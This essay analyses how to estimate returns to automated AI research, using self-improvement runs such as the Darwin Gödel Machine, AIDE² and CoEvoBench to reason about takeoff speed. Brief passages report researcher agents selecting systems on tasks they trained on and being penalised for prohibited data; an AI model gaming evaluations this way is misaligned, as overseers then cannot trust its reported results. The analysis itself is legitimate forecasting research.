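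Far more research went into the language models than into any of this. Google released Gemini 3 Flash, which powered the target agent, in December 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which powered the researcher agent, in April 2026. The engineers probably did much of their work with weaker models. They were also building a product, which has to stay compatible with existing features and run on existing infrastructure. The evolved agent didn't have to meet these requirements. Srikanth and colleagues describe the agents from the run as complex and hard to interpret, possibly with leftover parts that do nothing.

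Calendar time is a poor measure of labour. Srikanth and colleagues don't report the run's total cost or the engineering team's size, so we can't compare the two efforts in dollars or working hours.

The estimate of r also depends on the starting point. If we start from the simplified agent and ignore prior effort, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778 over 99 rewrites, which gives a naive r of 0.02. If we instead treat the run as a continuation of the engineers' work, and count each day of the run as one day of theirs, the grade rose from 0.749 to 0.778, or 0.055 doublings. Cumulative effort grew from 730 days to 738, or 0.016 doublings, so the naive r is about 3.5. Neither figure is a serious estimate, but the two differ by a factor of more than 100 even though they describe the same eight days.

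A fairer comparison would give a team of engineers the same starting agent, language models, tests and budget as the run.

### Why λ needs runs of different width

Even a long run with a known τ would not determine λ, one of the two parameters in r, because λ appears in the solution for constant labour only inside τ. With 80 iterations of prior effort, for example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's naive r is 1.32 if λ is 1, but 0.52 if λ is 0.39, as in computer chess.

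To measure λ, an experimenter has to vary the width of the run, that is, the number of researcher agents that work at the same time. Suppose that a narrow run with labour E₁ and a wide run with labour E₂ start from the same software, and that they take times t₁ and t₂ to reach the same quality. The production function then requires E₁^λ t₁ = E₂^λ t₂, and so

λ = log(t₁/t₂) / log(E₂/E₁)

If one researcher agent takes 80 hours to reach a given score and four agents take 40, λ is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. λ would be 1 if the four agents took 20 hours, and 0 if they took 80.

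This calculation avoids most of the problems with the other estimates. Prior effort cancels because both runs start from the same software, and β cancels because they end at the same quality. An ordinary benchmark score is good enough, because the experimenter doesn't need a unit in which doubling quality is meaningful. If the wide run also gets more testing capacity, λ describes the response to labour and experiment compute together. If the agents share a fixed testing capacity, λ describes the response to labour alone, which is what a takeoff on existing chips depends on.

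Published runs provide only weak evidence about returns to research effort. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran two iterations in parallel on SWE-bench Verified and four on Polyglot, but the two runs can't be used to estimate these returns because the benchmarks differ. Ren and colleagues came closer to a usable comparison by varying how many improvements ELITE develops in parallel in each round, with three runs at each setting.

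| Improvements developed in parallel | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 67.3% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 70.7% | 68.7% |
| 7 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| 9 | 88.9% | 70.0% | 68.0% |

These are final scores after the same number of rounds, not times to reach the same score, so any estimate of λ again depends on the unit used for software quality. On SWE-bench Pro, going from three parallel improvements to nine raised the gain from 22.8 to 28.9 percentage points. If the score measures software quality and β is 1, the gain should be proportional to E^λ, which gives a λ of about 0.2. If the odds of success are used instead of the score, the same results give a λ of about 0.6. On the other two benchmarks, nine parallel improvements did slightly worse than seven.

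Comparing widths would also test the input measure. Erdil and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on a measure of research input for predictions until the data can at least reject a λ of zero, and many historical measures fail this test. An experimenter who assigns widths at random can run the test directly. If wide runs reached a given score no sooner than narrow ones, the number of agents would be the wrong measure of input.

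## Short runs and long-run returns

The naive estimate of 0.21 assumes that the returns in a two-week run continue for as long as a takeoff lasts. But a run can produce a much better agent simply because the starting agent had a few faults that were easy to fix. Once the researcher agent has fixed them, progress may stop.

### A lasting rate of growth or a one-off rise

Suppose three agents start with a quality of 1, and the first rewrite raises each to 1.10. The first agent continues to improve by 10 per cent per round, as the idea production function predicts for constant labour if β is 0. The second gains 0.10 per round, which corresponds to a β of 1. The third has a maximum quality of 3, and each rewrite closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap.

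| Round | 10 per cent per round | 0.10 per round | Ceiling at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 117 | 6.00 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 11.00 | 2.99 |

After three rounds, the agents differ by less than 4 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final score has a standard error of about 7 per cent of its value, so a test of that precision couldn't distinguish the agents. Yet the agent with the ceiling can double only 1.58 times in total, and the 17-month forecast by Chan and colleagues requires about nine doublings.

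An experimenter who didn't know about the ceiling would also get a different β at each stage. In continuous form, that agent's growth rate is proportional to (3−A)/A. A 1 per cent rise in A lowers this rate by 3/(3−A) per cent, so the experimenter would measure β as 3/(3−A). This β is 1.5 at the start, 3 when A reaches 2, and 6 when A reaches 2.5. If λ is 1, the estimate of r falls from 0.67 to 0.17. The changing estimate reflects how close this agent is to its ceiling, not how quickly AI research in general gets harder.

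### How gains arrive within a run

The runs in *CoEvoBench* look most like the agent with a ceiling. The experimenters split each run at the first candidate, the first new version that the researcher agent tested on the tasks for comparing versions. In runs that improved on the starting agent, the first candidate typically brought about three quarters of the total gain. This pattern appeared in all five areas. In 25 of the 28 improving runs that passed the audit, the first rise was also the largest.

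Gains also became rarer. When a researcher agent tested five or more candidates, the share that beat all earlier scores fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the work that followed the first candidate. But new bests would become rarer even if the candidates came in random order, because each candidate has more earlier scores to beat than the last. With nine candidates in random order, the kth has a 1/k chance of being the best so far. That chance averages 32 per cent for candidates 2 to 5 and 14 per cent for candidates 6 to 9, which is also a fall of more than half.

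The experimenters shuffled the order of the candidates within each run and compared the results with those from the real order. Candidates from the first half set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, which suggests that feedback helped early on. Candidates from the second half set new bests no more often than they would by chance.

We still can't conclude that β is high. The comparison counts candidates rather than hours, and the first candidate may take much longer to develop than later ones. If it took three quarters of the working time and brought three quarters of the gain, progress was steady, which corresponds to a β of about 1 when the score measures quality. The starting agents also scored only about 1 per cent. In bug fixing, for instance, the small model couldn't follow the required action format. Fixing such a fault brings a large gain that later changes can't repeat.

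The researcher agents also had not exhausted the possible improvements. The audited systems averaged only 21.8 per cent with the weights the agents had trained, but 33.9 per cent when the experimenters combined the same scaffolds with the weights of the instruction-trained version of the model. Better weights were therefore possible, though perhaps the agents could not have produced them with four GPUs in one day.

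Some researcher agents also made poor use of their results. On terminal tasks, Qwen3.8-max found that its trained model was no better than the original, so it generated more data and trained again. GPT-6 Astra gave up on training after one unfavourable comparison. In the idea production function, such bad decisions reduce effective research labour rather than raise β.

The gains in AIDE² were more spread out. Its starting agent already worked reasonably well, and the last of the accepted rewrites came as late as step 85. We can compare this with chance too. If the grades of 100 agents came in random order, the expected number of new bests after the starting agent would be

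1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The main run had seven, but the two other runs that Srikanth and colleagues completed had two and four. If those runs were equally long, the average of 4.3 is almost exactly what a random order would give. The main run looks better in its later stages, with five new bests from step 10 onwards where chance would give about 2.3. (Rewrites that failed to run received no grade, so the true expectations are slightly lower.)

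The improvements were still real, since the final agent also did better on separate benchmarks. But the number of acceptances is weak evidence that each improvement helped produce the next, because keeping the best of 100 varied agents yields a good agent even if none of them builds on another.

β is also hard to estimate from this run. If improvements were quickly getting harder to find, the gaps between acceptances would have lengthened, but from step 6 onwards they were 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 rewrites. In programming contests, the agent gained 3.8 points per rewrite up to step 47 and 2.0 per rewrite from there to step 85, a decline that noise could easily explain. The run does show that gains from rewriting a scaffold can continue past the first few changes, but not whether they would have continued beyond 99 rewrites.

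### A fixed set of possible changes

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a general reason why gains shrink. Suppose quality is a score between 0 and 1 and each round of revision raises it. An agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8, so it can gain 0.1 at most eight times. However many rounds there are, the total gain can't exceed the difference between the starting score and 1, so the gain per round must eventually shrink towards zero.

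The ceiling may be well below a perfect score if the agent can make only certain kinds of change. The ceiling stays the same as long as the set of changes the agent can make does. Gains can stay above some minimum size only if that set keeps growing, and even then they may fall below it because the new changes may improve the score less and less.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions about a scaffold around a frozen model. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can make new changes possible. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then reuse it in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before, even though its model is the same. The second is that the model's weights set a ceiling on what any scaffold can achieve. Together, these assumptions imply that progress may speed up for a while but must eventually level off.

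The main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² kept the model frozen, so by this argument they would eventually have stalled regardless of the returns to AI research as a whole. Ord also expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly, because the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research.

The proof depends on the score having a maximum. The odds of success have no maximum, so they could keep doubling while gains in the score shrink toward zero. Shrinking gains also don't prove that there is a ceiling. With constant labour and a β of 2, quality eventually grows in proportion to the square root of time, so each round adds less than the one before, but quality still grows without limit.

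In the same paper's experiments, agents revised their answers to a task, not their own scaffolds. Two Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. For the stronger model, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029, partly because solved problems left no room for improvement. The number of attempts that could still improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275, and those that remained were harder.

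Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company and found that the amount of code changed usually fell during a session, but they found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People probably make the large changes first and then polish the result, whether or not they are running out of possible changes. Software as a whole kept improving even though changes shrank within individual sessions, so a decline within one session is a poor guide to long-run returns.

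To find out whether a fixed set of changes really causes the slowdown, they propose an experiment that nobody has yet run. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds:

- one without tools
- one that can run tests
- one that can also search code
- one that can write new tools during the run and keep them

Every agent would work on the same tasks in every round, even after solving them. The experimenters would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in many attempts, as a rough measure of what it can solve at all. If the hypothesis is right, this share should level off for each of the first three scaffolds, and at a higher level when an added tool lets the agent solve new tasks. Only the agent that writes its own tools could keep raising its limit during the run. If all four scaffolds levelled off at the same share, the added tools would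 not have expanded what the model could solve.

### New models and new methods

Takeoff models describe a much broader process than rewriting one scaffold. Automated researchers could also train new models, invent training methods and design new architectures, and each could make new scaffold improvements possible. A run that quickly exhausts the scaffold improvements available for one frozen model may therefore understate the long-run returns.

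The longest run in *CoEvoBench* is a small example. GPT-6 Astra produced 16 candidates for the agent that operates everyday apps. After quick early gains, only two candidates improved on the best score, and both times the researcher had revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to suit it. Computer chess went through a larger shift of this kind in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. A record of the engine that ended in 2019 would not include the resulting jump in playing strength.

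A short run can't establish the long-run value of r. Suppose that each generation of methods allows 1.5 doublings of software quality before it stops yielding gains. In the long run, r is 1.5 if cumulative research effort has to double to reach the end of each new generation, and 0.75 if it has to quadruple. A run within a single generation would show the same early gains and the same exhaustion in both cases.

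The possibility of new methods is a reason to distrust a low estimate of r from a short run, but it isn't evidence that the true r is above 1. Historical estimates are more informative about whether r is above 1 because they cover periods when researchers introduced new methods, though computing power also grew rapidly in those periods.

It also matters whether the new methods improve capability or efficiency. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater capability raises the limit on how much research AI systems could do, but only greater efficiency adds automated researchers, by letting the same chips run more of them. Without efficiency gains, the number of researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain even exponential growth when ideas are getting harder to find.

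### Research that has to happen in sequence

A self-improvement run usually involves a few agents and short experiments, so limits that appear only when millions of automated researchers work at once wouldn't show up in it. The idea production function doesn't include such limits. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times as fast, whether their number rises from 10 to 1,000 or from 10 million to 1 billion.

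Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar constraints. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't shorten each run indefinitely. Researchers also need time to learn from each other's results and combine their work.

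Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the available input and the amount this technology can absorb.

This limit is easy to add to the equation for full automation. Suppose that the number of researchers who can work usefully at once is proportional to A^φ (φ is the Greek letter phi). When the limit binds, A^φ takes the place of A in the formula for research labour, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

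A^(φλ−β)

Progress then accelerates only if φ exceeds β/λ, which is 1/r. The table uses the exponents from Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give a threshold of about 0.72.

| φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.76 | The usual acceleration |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | Slower acceleration |
| 0.72 | 1.00 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | Progress slows |

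The first three rows correspond to the cases Trammell distinguishes. An r below 1 still rules out acceleration in his model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees it. The outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied.

Automation could raise the limit sharply. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But they tend to make the same mistakes. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave the same 55 software problems to 30 agents from one model family, most of the agents failed on each of 23 problems, and at least one problem was solved by none of them. Adding more copies of the same model may therefore achieve little until developers make the copies more diverse.

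A λ measured by comparing one agent with four may not apply to a much larger workforce. Four agents might work almost four times as fast as one even if adding agents beyond a hundred brings no further speedup.

### The delay between rounds of research

The takeoff equation also assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, but developers have to build and deploy a better system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time one cycle of this loop takes the generation time. It can be seconds for a change to a scaffold, months for a new pre-training method, and decades for a new chipmaking technology. AIDE² completed a rewrite about every two hours, so its run provides little evidence about improvements that require training a new frontier model.

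In Ord's model, quality rises in steps, and each step takes one generation time. Every step adds a finite amount, so quality can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps take place before then. This requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, the total is four years. If no step can take less than a day, quality stays finite at every date, however large the gains from each step become.

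Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. The next table shows the forecast by Chan and colleagues with a delay added, so that improved systems join the research only once every three months and research labour stays constant in between.

| Months since full automation | Doublings without a delay | Doublings with three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
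| 12 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| 24 | Infinite since month 19 | 6.7 |
| 30 | Infinite since month 19 | 10.9 |

With the delay, nine doublings take about 27 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get the same result from a continuous equation with a fixed delay. If r is above 1, the total number of doublings in their model eventually grows by a factor of about r during each delay.

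Ord considers it plausible that developers will shorten the generation time until they reach some minimum, while each generation improves quality by a roughly constant percentage. Growth would then speed up as generations became shorter, settle into a very fast exponential, and level off near some limit on quality. A measurement made during the first phase would give a misleading picture of the later ones.

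Ord concludes that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the equation behind them. Suppose a system improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, quality grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though it may seem to be heading for infinity. Ord still counts increasing returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion.

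It takes many improvements even to show that progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues study a model in which improvements arrive at random times and each raises quality by the same fraction h. They ask how many an observer must see to distinguish a constant rate of arrival from an accelerating one. The approximate answer is

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = (λ−β) ln(1+h)

For an error level of 5 per cent, z is 1.645. With the exponents from Chan and colleagues, the observer needs about 29 improvements if each raises quality by 10 per cent, and about 130 if each raises it by 1 per cent. These figures assume that the observer sees every improvement and already knows the initial rate at which improvements arrive and how quickly that rate would accelerate. An experimenter who had to estimate these quantities from the same run would need more improvements, but the main AIDE² run accepted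 only seven.

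## Whether a better agent does research faster

The naive estimate of 0.21 also depends on the assumption that research labour rises in proportion to software quality (E = kA). Three experiments provide evidence on this, but none measures the relationship.

### The feedback elasticity

A more general assumption is E = kA^θ. The exponent θ (theta), the feedback elasticity, is the percentage by which research labour rises when software quality rises by 1 per cent. Substituting it into the idea production function gives

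(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(θλ−β)

Growth accelerates if θλ > β, or equivalently if θ > 1/r. θ has to exceed 0.72 with the average r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, and 1.2 with the chess estimate of 0.83. If θ is zero, better software doesn't help research, and growth slows for any β above zero.

Like r, θ depends on the unit of quality, but the two distortions cancel in the product θr, which has to exceed 1.

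If A measures how cheaply the researcher agents run, θ is 1, because halving the cost doubles the number of copies. But most self-improvement runs use only a few researcher agents and don't add more as the software gets cheaper to run. Research then speeds up only if the agents produce rewrites sooner or produce better ones.

Faster rewriting hardly helps, because testing takes up most of the budget. In AIDE², every version of the agent has the same budget for each task, so testing doesn't use less as the agents improve. Research therefore speeds up mainly through better rewrites, and a new scaffold may not improve those much. For example, a tool that replaces single lines of a file helps an agent fix bugs and edit its own code, but it doesn't help the agent decide what to build. That decision depends largely on the language model, which most runs keep frozen, so θ may be far below 1 when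 only the scaffold improves.

θ could also be well above 1. Suppose that an important discovery takes ten steps and an agent gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. It succeeds in about 11 per cent of its attempts. If its reliability per step rises by a tenth, to 88 per cent, it succeeds in 28 per cent of attempts, so the better agent is worth 2.6 of the old ones. Here θ is 10 if we measure quality by reliability per step, though it can't stay that high because reliability can't exceed 100 per cent. And if the old agents all share the same blind spot, no number of them can replace an agent without it.

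### A researcher that never improves

The most direct way to detect feedback is to repeat a self-improvement run with the researcher agent held fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran this control for the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the starting agent to make every rewrite, however good the later versions became.

| | Self-improving researcher | Fixed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 50.0% | 39.0% |
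| Best score on the Polyglot subset | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| New versions that could still edit code (SWE-bench run) | 51.3% | 32.5% |

A control is necessary because a run can also speed up for reasons unrelated to the researcher's ability. *Mendel Gödel Machine* models one such reason, which is that the same editor finds faults more easily when it has more failures to compare. A failed task shows only that at least one of the scaffold parts it needs is faulty. If it needs five parts and one is faulty, an editor that picks a part at random has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and the two tasks share only two parts, the editor can pick between those two, and its chance rises to one in two.

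The control scored lower on both benchmarks, and its gains tapered off early. This may be because the improving agents broke their own code less often (last row of the table). But Zhang and colleagues give only one result per benchmark for the control, apparently from a single run. The only repeats are the three Polyglot runs of the full method, which averaged 40.7 per cent. If results with a fixed researcher vary as little as those did, a score as far from that average as the control's 28 per cent would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. This is moderate evidence of feedback on Polyglot. For SWE-bench we have no measure of how much runs vary.

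A self-improving variant that always rewrote the highest-scoring version reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot, hardly better than the control. So the rule for choosing which version to rewrite mattered about as much as whether the researcher improved.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agents in the Polyglot run, but the final scaffold hardly raised Claude's own Polyglot score. By that measure, Claude had barely improved as a researcher, yet its run ended ten points above the control. Either the scaffold made Claude better at rewriting agents in a way that Polyglot doesn't test, in which case the Polyglot score is a poor measure of research ability, or much of the gap was luck.

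### What the control implies about θ

We can use the SWE-bench scores to see how much the control tells us about acceleration. Set the quality of the starting agent to 1 and let c be its initial rate of progress. After t iterations, the production function gives

A^β = 1 + βct with a fixed researcher

A^(β−θλ) = 1 + (β−θλ)ct with a self-improving researcher

If the score measures quality, the fixed researcher reached a quality of 1.95 and the self-improving one reached 2.5. If both runs also had the same number of iterations, then for any assumed β we can solve the first equation for ct and then the second for θλ.

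| Assumed β | Implied θλ | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 5.3 |

The feedback is substantial in every row, but progress accelerates only if β is below about 0.9. Two final scores aren't enough to determine β, but the control's whole curve could be, because a fixed researcher's progress slows only as improvements get harder to find. The early tapering suggests a high β, though a ceiling on what the frozen model can do would produce the same pattern.

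Noise in the control's score adds to the uncertainty. If Zhang and colleagues scored the control on 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points. With β at 1, moving the score by one standard error gives a θλ of 0.57 in one direction and 1.38 in the other, which is enough to reverse the conclusion.

Unlike estimating r, this method doesn't require separate values for λ and θ, because acceleration depends only on their product and on β.

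### Swapping the researcher agent

The main run of AIDE² provides no evidence about θ, because the human-engineered agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call an ignition test, in which a discovered agent replaces the human-engineered one as researcher.

The best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run, which appeared at step 47, was the target in six new runs of 50 steps each. In three of them it was also the researcher, so it began by rewriting its own code. In the other three, the human-engineered agent was the researcher.

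The discovered agent produced accepted improvements, so it could at least do the job. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as researcher and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent, a gap smaller than the normal variation between versions. The main run, which also used the human-engineered researcher and continued from the same target for about 50 more steps, ended at 0.778.

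The runs with the discovered agent came close to their final grade after roughly 20 steps instead of 40. Taken literally, this means the agent did research twice as fast. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were only three runs in each group and the final grades varied.

Even if the doubling of speed were reliable, we would also need to know how much better the discovered agent was in general to calculate θ. θλ would be 1 if it was twice as good as the human-engineered agent, but about 7 if it was only 10 per cent better. On other benchmarks, the discovered agent ranged from no better than the human-engineered agent to nearly double its gain in weather forecasting, which is itself a noisy result.

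The ignition test also compares two agents from different lines of development. It shows whether to promote the discovered agent, but to estimate θ within the run, Srikanth and colleagues would have to compare how that agent and its ancestor, the simplified agent from step 0, perform as the researcher.

### Better researchers with the same budget

*CoEvoBench* provides the clearest evidence that a researcher's quality matters. Its five researchers had the same target agent and budget but achieved very different gains. The gains in the table are in percentage points, and the last three columns are for the larger target.

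| Researcher | Gain with the larger target | Gain with the smaller target | Scaffold edits per run | Training jobs per run | Part of the gain due to new weights, where submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.1 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.2 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 8.3 | 11.5 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
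| Kimi K3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

The amount of activity doesn't explain the ranking. Kimi K3 started more than three times as many training jobs per run as GPT-6 Astra, and Qwen3.8-max edited the scaffold almost as often as Claude Opus 5. According to the experimenters, the stronger researchers made better use of their results. Qwen3.8-max often chose its final system based on scores from tasks it had also used for training, so it couldn't distinguish a real improvement from memorization. GPT-6 Astra retested its best candidates on separate tasks before choosing.

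We can roughly estimate how many weaker researchers one strong researcher might replace. If the score measures quality and β is 1, the gain after a fixed time is proportional to E^λ. GPT-6 Astra's gain was 4.4 times Kimi K3's. If λ is 1, one GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to 4.4 copies of Kimi K3. If λ is 0.39, as in computer chess, it is equivalent to about 45, because extra copies add little. We would expect this kind of result if θ were above 1.

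But *CoEvoBench* compares products from different companies, not successive generations of one system. None of the models that acted as researchers built the next one, and the small agents they improved were never used as researchers. We also don't know how much the five models differ in software quality. If GPT-6 Astra's software is twice as good as Kimi K3's, the 4.4-fold difference in gains implies a θλ of 2.1, but if it is ten times as good, θλ is 0.64.

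Factors other than the language models may explain part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra used OpenAI's Codex as its scaffold, while the other four used Anthropic's Claude Code. The penalty for using prohibited data also lowered some of the other researchers' scores but none of GPT-6 Astra's. The order of the three weaker models changed with the target, with GLM-5.3 dropping from third place to last.

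### Can self-improvement offset diminishing returns?

Srikanth and colleagues argue that a better agent can do research faster. In ordinary research and development, they write, the research process produces better tools and products but doesn't become more efficient itself. As the remaining problems get harder, progress takes more and more human effort. An agent that improves the research process could make each later dollar of research produce more progress. Zhang and colleagues justify their key assumption in a similar way, on the grounds that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task.

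In the model, any θ above zero partly offsets diminishing returns, because the growth rate then scales as A^(θλ−β) instead of A^(−β). The Darwin Gödel Machine's control supports a partial offset. A complete offset requires θλ to be at least β, which none of the experiments demonstrates.

Srikanth and colleagues set a similar standard. They expect diminishing returns to become accelerating ones only if the discovered agents are better at running the discovery process than the agent that discovered them. Their test could not establish that the discovered agents were better at this.

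Srikanth and colleagues' best evidence is that the improved agents did better at a fixed cost on AI research tasks that were new to them. This is a real increase in effective research labour, even if the agents are no better at rewriting themselves. We don't know how large the increase is, because Srikanth and colleagues report only scores. We also don't know how much it would speed up AI research outside the benchmarks.

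They also point out that automation shifts part of the bottleneck from engineers' time to computing power. Progress could then continue for as long as developers keep adding chips. But that progress would come from increasing the research input, as companies already do to cope with diminishing returns, so it would not show that better software makes up for harder problems.

### Feedback in AI development as a whole

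Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate feedback for AI companies rather than for a single run. The nine economists ask whether AI progress would speed up even if human labour and computing power stayed constant, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their main calculation it requires the product of three effects to exceed 1:

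- **The return to research** is the ratio λ/β, or r.
- **The response of research effort to capabilities** is how much more research a company can do when its AI systems become more capable.
- **The response of capabilities to efficiency** is how much more capable the systems become when the training software becomes more efficient.

The last two effects multiply to θ, so the condition is again θλ > β. Splitting θ lets researchers look for separate data on each part. Research effort here combines people, AI researchers and experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments appears as a weaker response of research effort, and r does not have to be corrected separately.

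Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of training efficiency by that of research inputs. Training efficiency triples each year, and so do staff and experiment compute, so r equals 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. If doubling efficiency adds the same amount, one point corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15 per cent. With r at 1, research effort has to rise by at least 15 per cent per point for progress to accelerate. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

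How research effort responds to capabilities is the hardest of the three to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham also consider the effect of capabilities on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

Their rough estimate starts in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. This gives a θ of about 0.56.

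The true figure for that period is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity because experiments also need chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 3 per cent per point.

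The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency improves. If research effort triples each year, these estimates give quite different thresholds.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | r | Required rise in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
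| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

The estimate of 9 per cent exceeds the threshold only in the last row. The estimate of ten times a year covers the whole process of building a model, while the estimate of three times covers only pre-training. But companies have recently increased their use of AI for research very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting this increase would raise the growth rate of research effort, lower r and raise the threshold.

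Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the uncertain effect from spending. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number for how much a gain in capability is worth in extra copies. Older studies estimate that number at between 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. At 0.3, AI researchers would have to take up about half of the budget to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. No public figures exist for the actual share.

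These figures are all averages over a period in which AI systems became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate would have been 17 per cent per point, above the threshold of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how strong feedback could fade. If AI researchers can improve only one of two steps in building an AI system, progress may accelerate until the other step accounts for nearly all of the cost. They call this a growth spurt. Rewriting a scaffold could also produce only a spurt if the frozen model comes to limit progress, so a θ measured early in a run could be much higher than the value that applies later.

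## Experiments that could estimate the returns

None of the self-improvement runs described so far varied the amount of research labour, the quality of the starting software and the quality of the researcher separately. An experiment that did could measure λ, β and θλ one at a time. It would also avoid the guesses about prior effort and benchmark units that make the naive estimate unreliable.

### One change at a time

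To give software quality a clear unit, the researcher agents should speed up a fixed job, such as training a small language model to a set level of accuracy. In every run, the experimenters record how long the agents need to make the code 20 per cent faster than it was at the start. According to the idea production function, that time is

t = A₀^β (1.2^β − 1) / (βE^λ)

where A₀ is the speed of the starting code. Doubling the labour divides t by 2^λ. Starting from code that is twice as fast multiplies it by 2^β. The other terms cancel when we compare two runs.

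The table gives an invented example. The pace is the growth rate of the code's speed, relative to the baseline run.

| Run | Hours for a 20% speed-up | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: four agents, original code | 30 | 1 | – |
| Eight agents instead of four | 20 | 1.5 | λ = log₂(1.5) = 0.58 |
| Starting code that is already twice as fast | 50 | 0.6 | β = −log₂(0.6) = 0.74 |
| Researcher agents built with the faster code, on the same budget | 25 | 1.2 | θλ = log₂(1.2) = 0.26 |

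In this example λ/β is 0.79, so progress would slow down even if research labour rose in proportion to software quality. The measured feedback is less than proportional, so θλ/β is only 0.36. After one doubling of software quality, the better researcher works on the harder problem at 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 times the original pace, so the next doubling takes 39 per cent longer.

The conclusion would reverse if the new researcher multiplied the pace by more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which means finishing in under 18 hours instead of 25. It would also reverse if the difficulty of finding improvements rose more slowly. With the same new researcher, progress would accelerate if the run with better starting code took less than 36 hours instead of 50.

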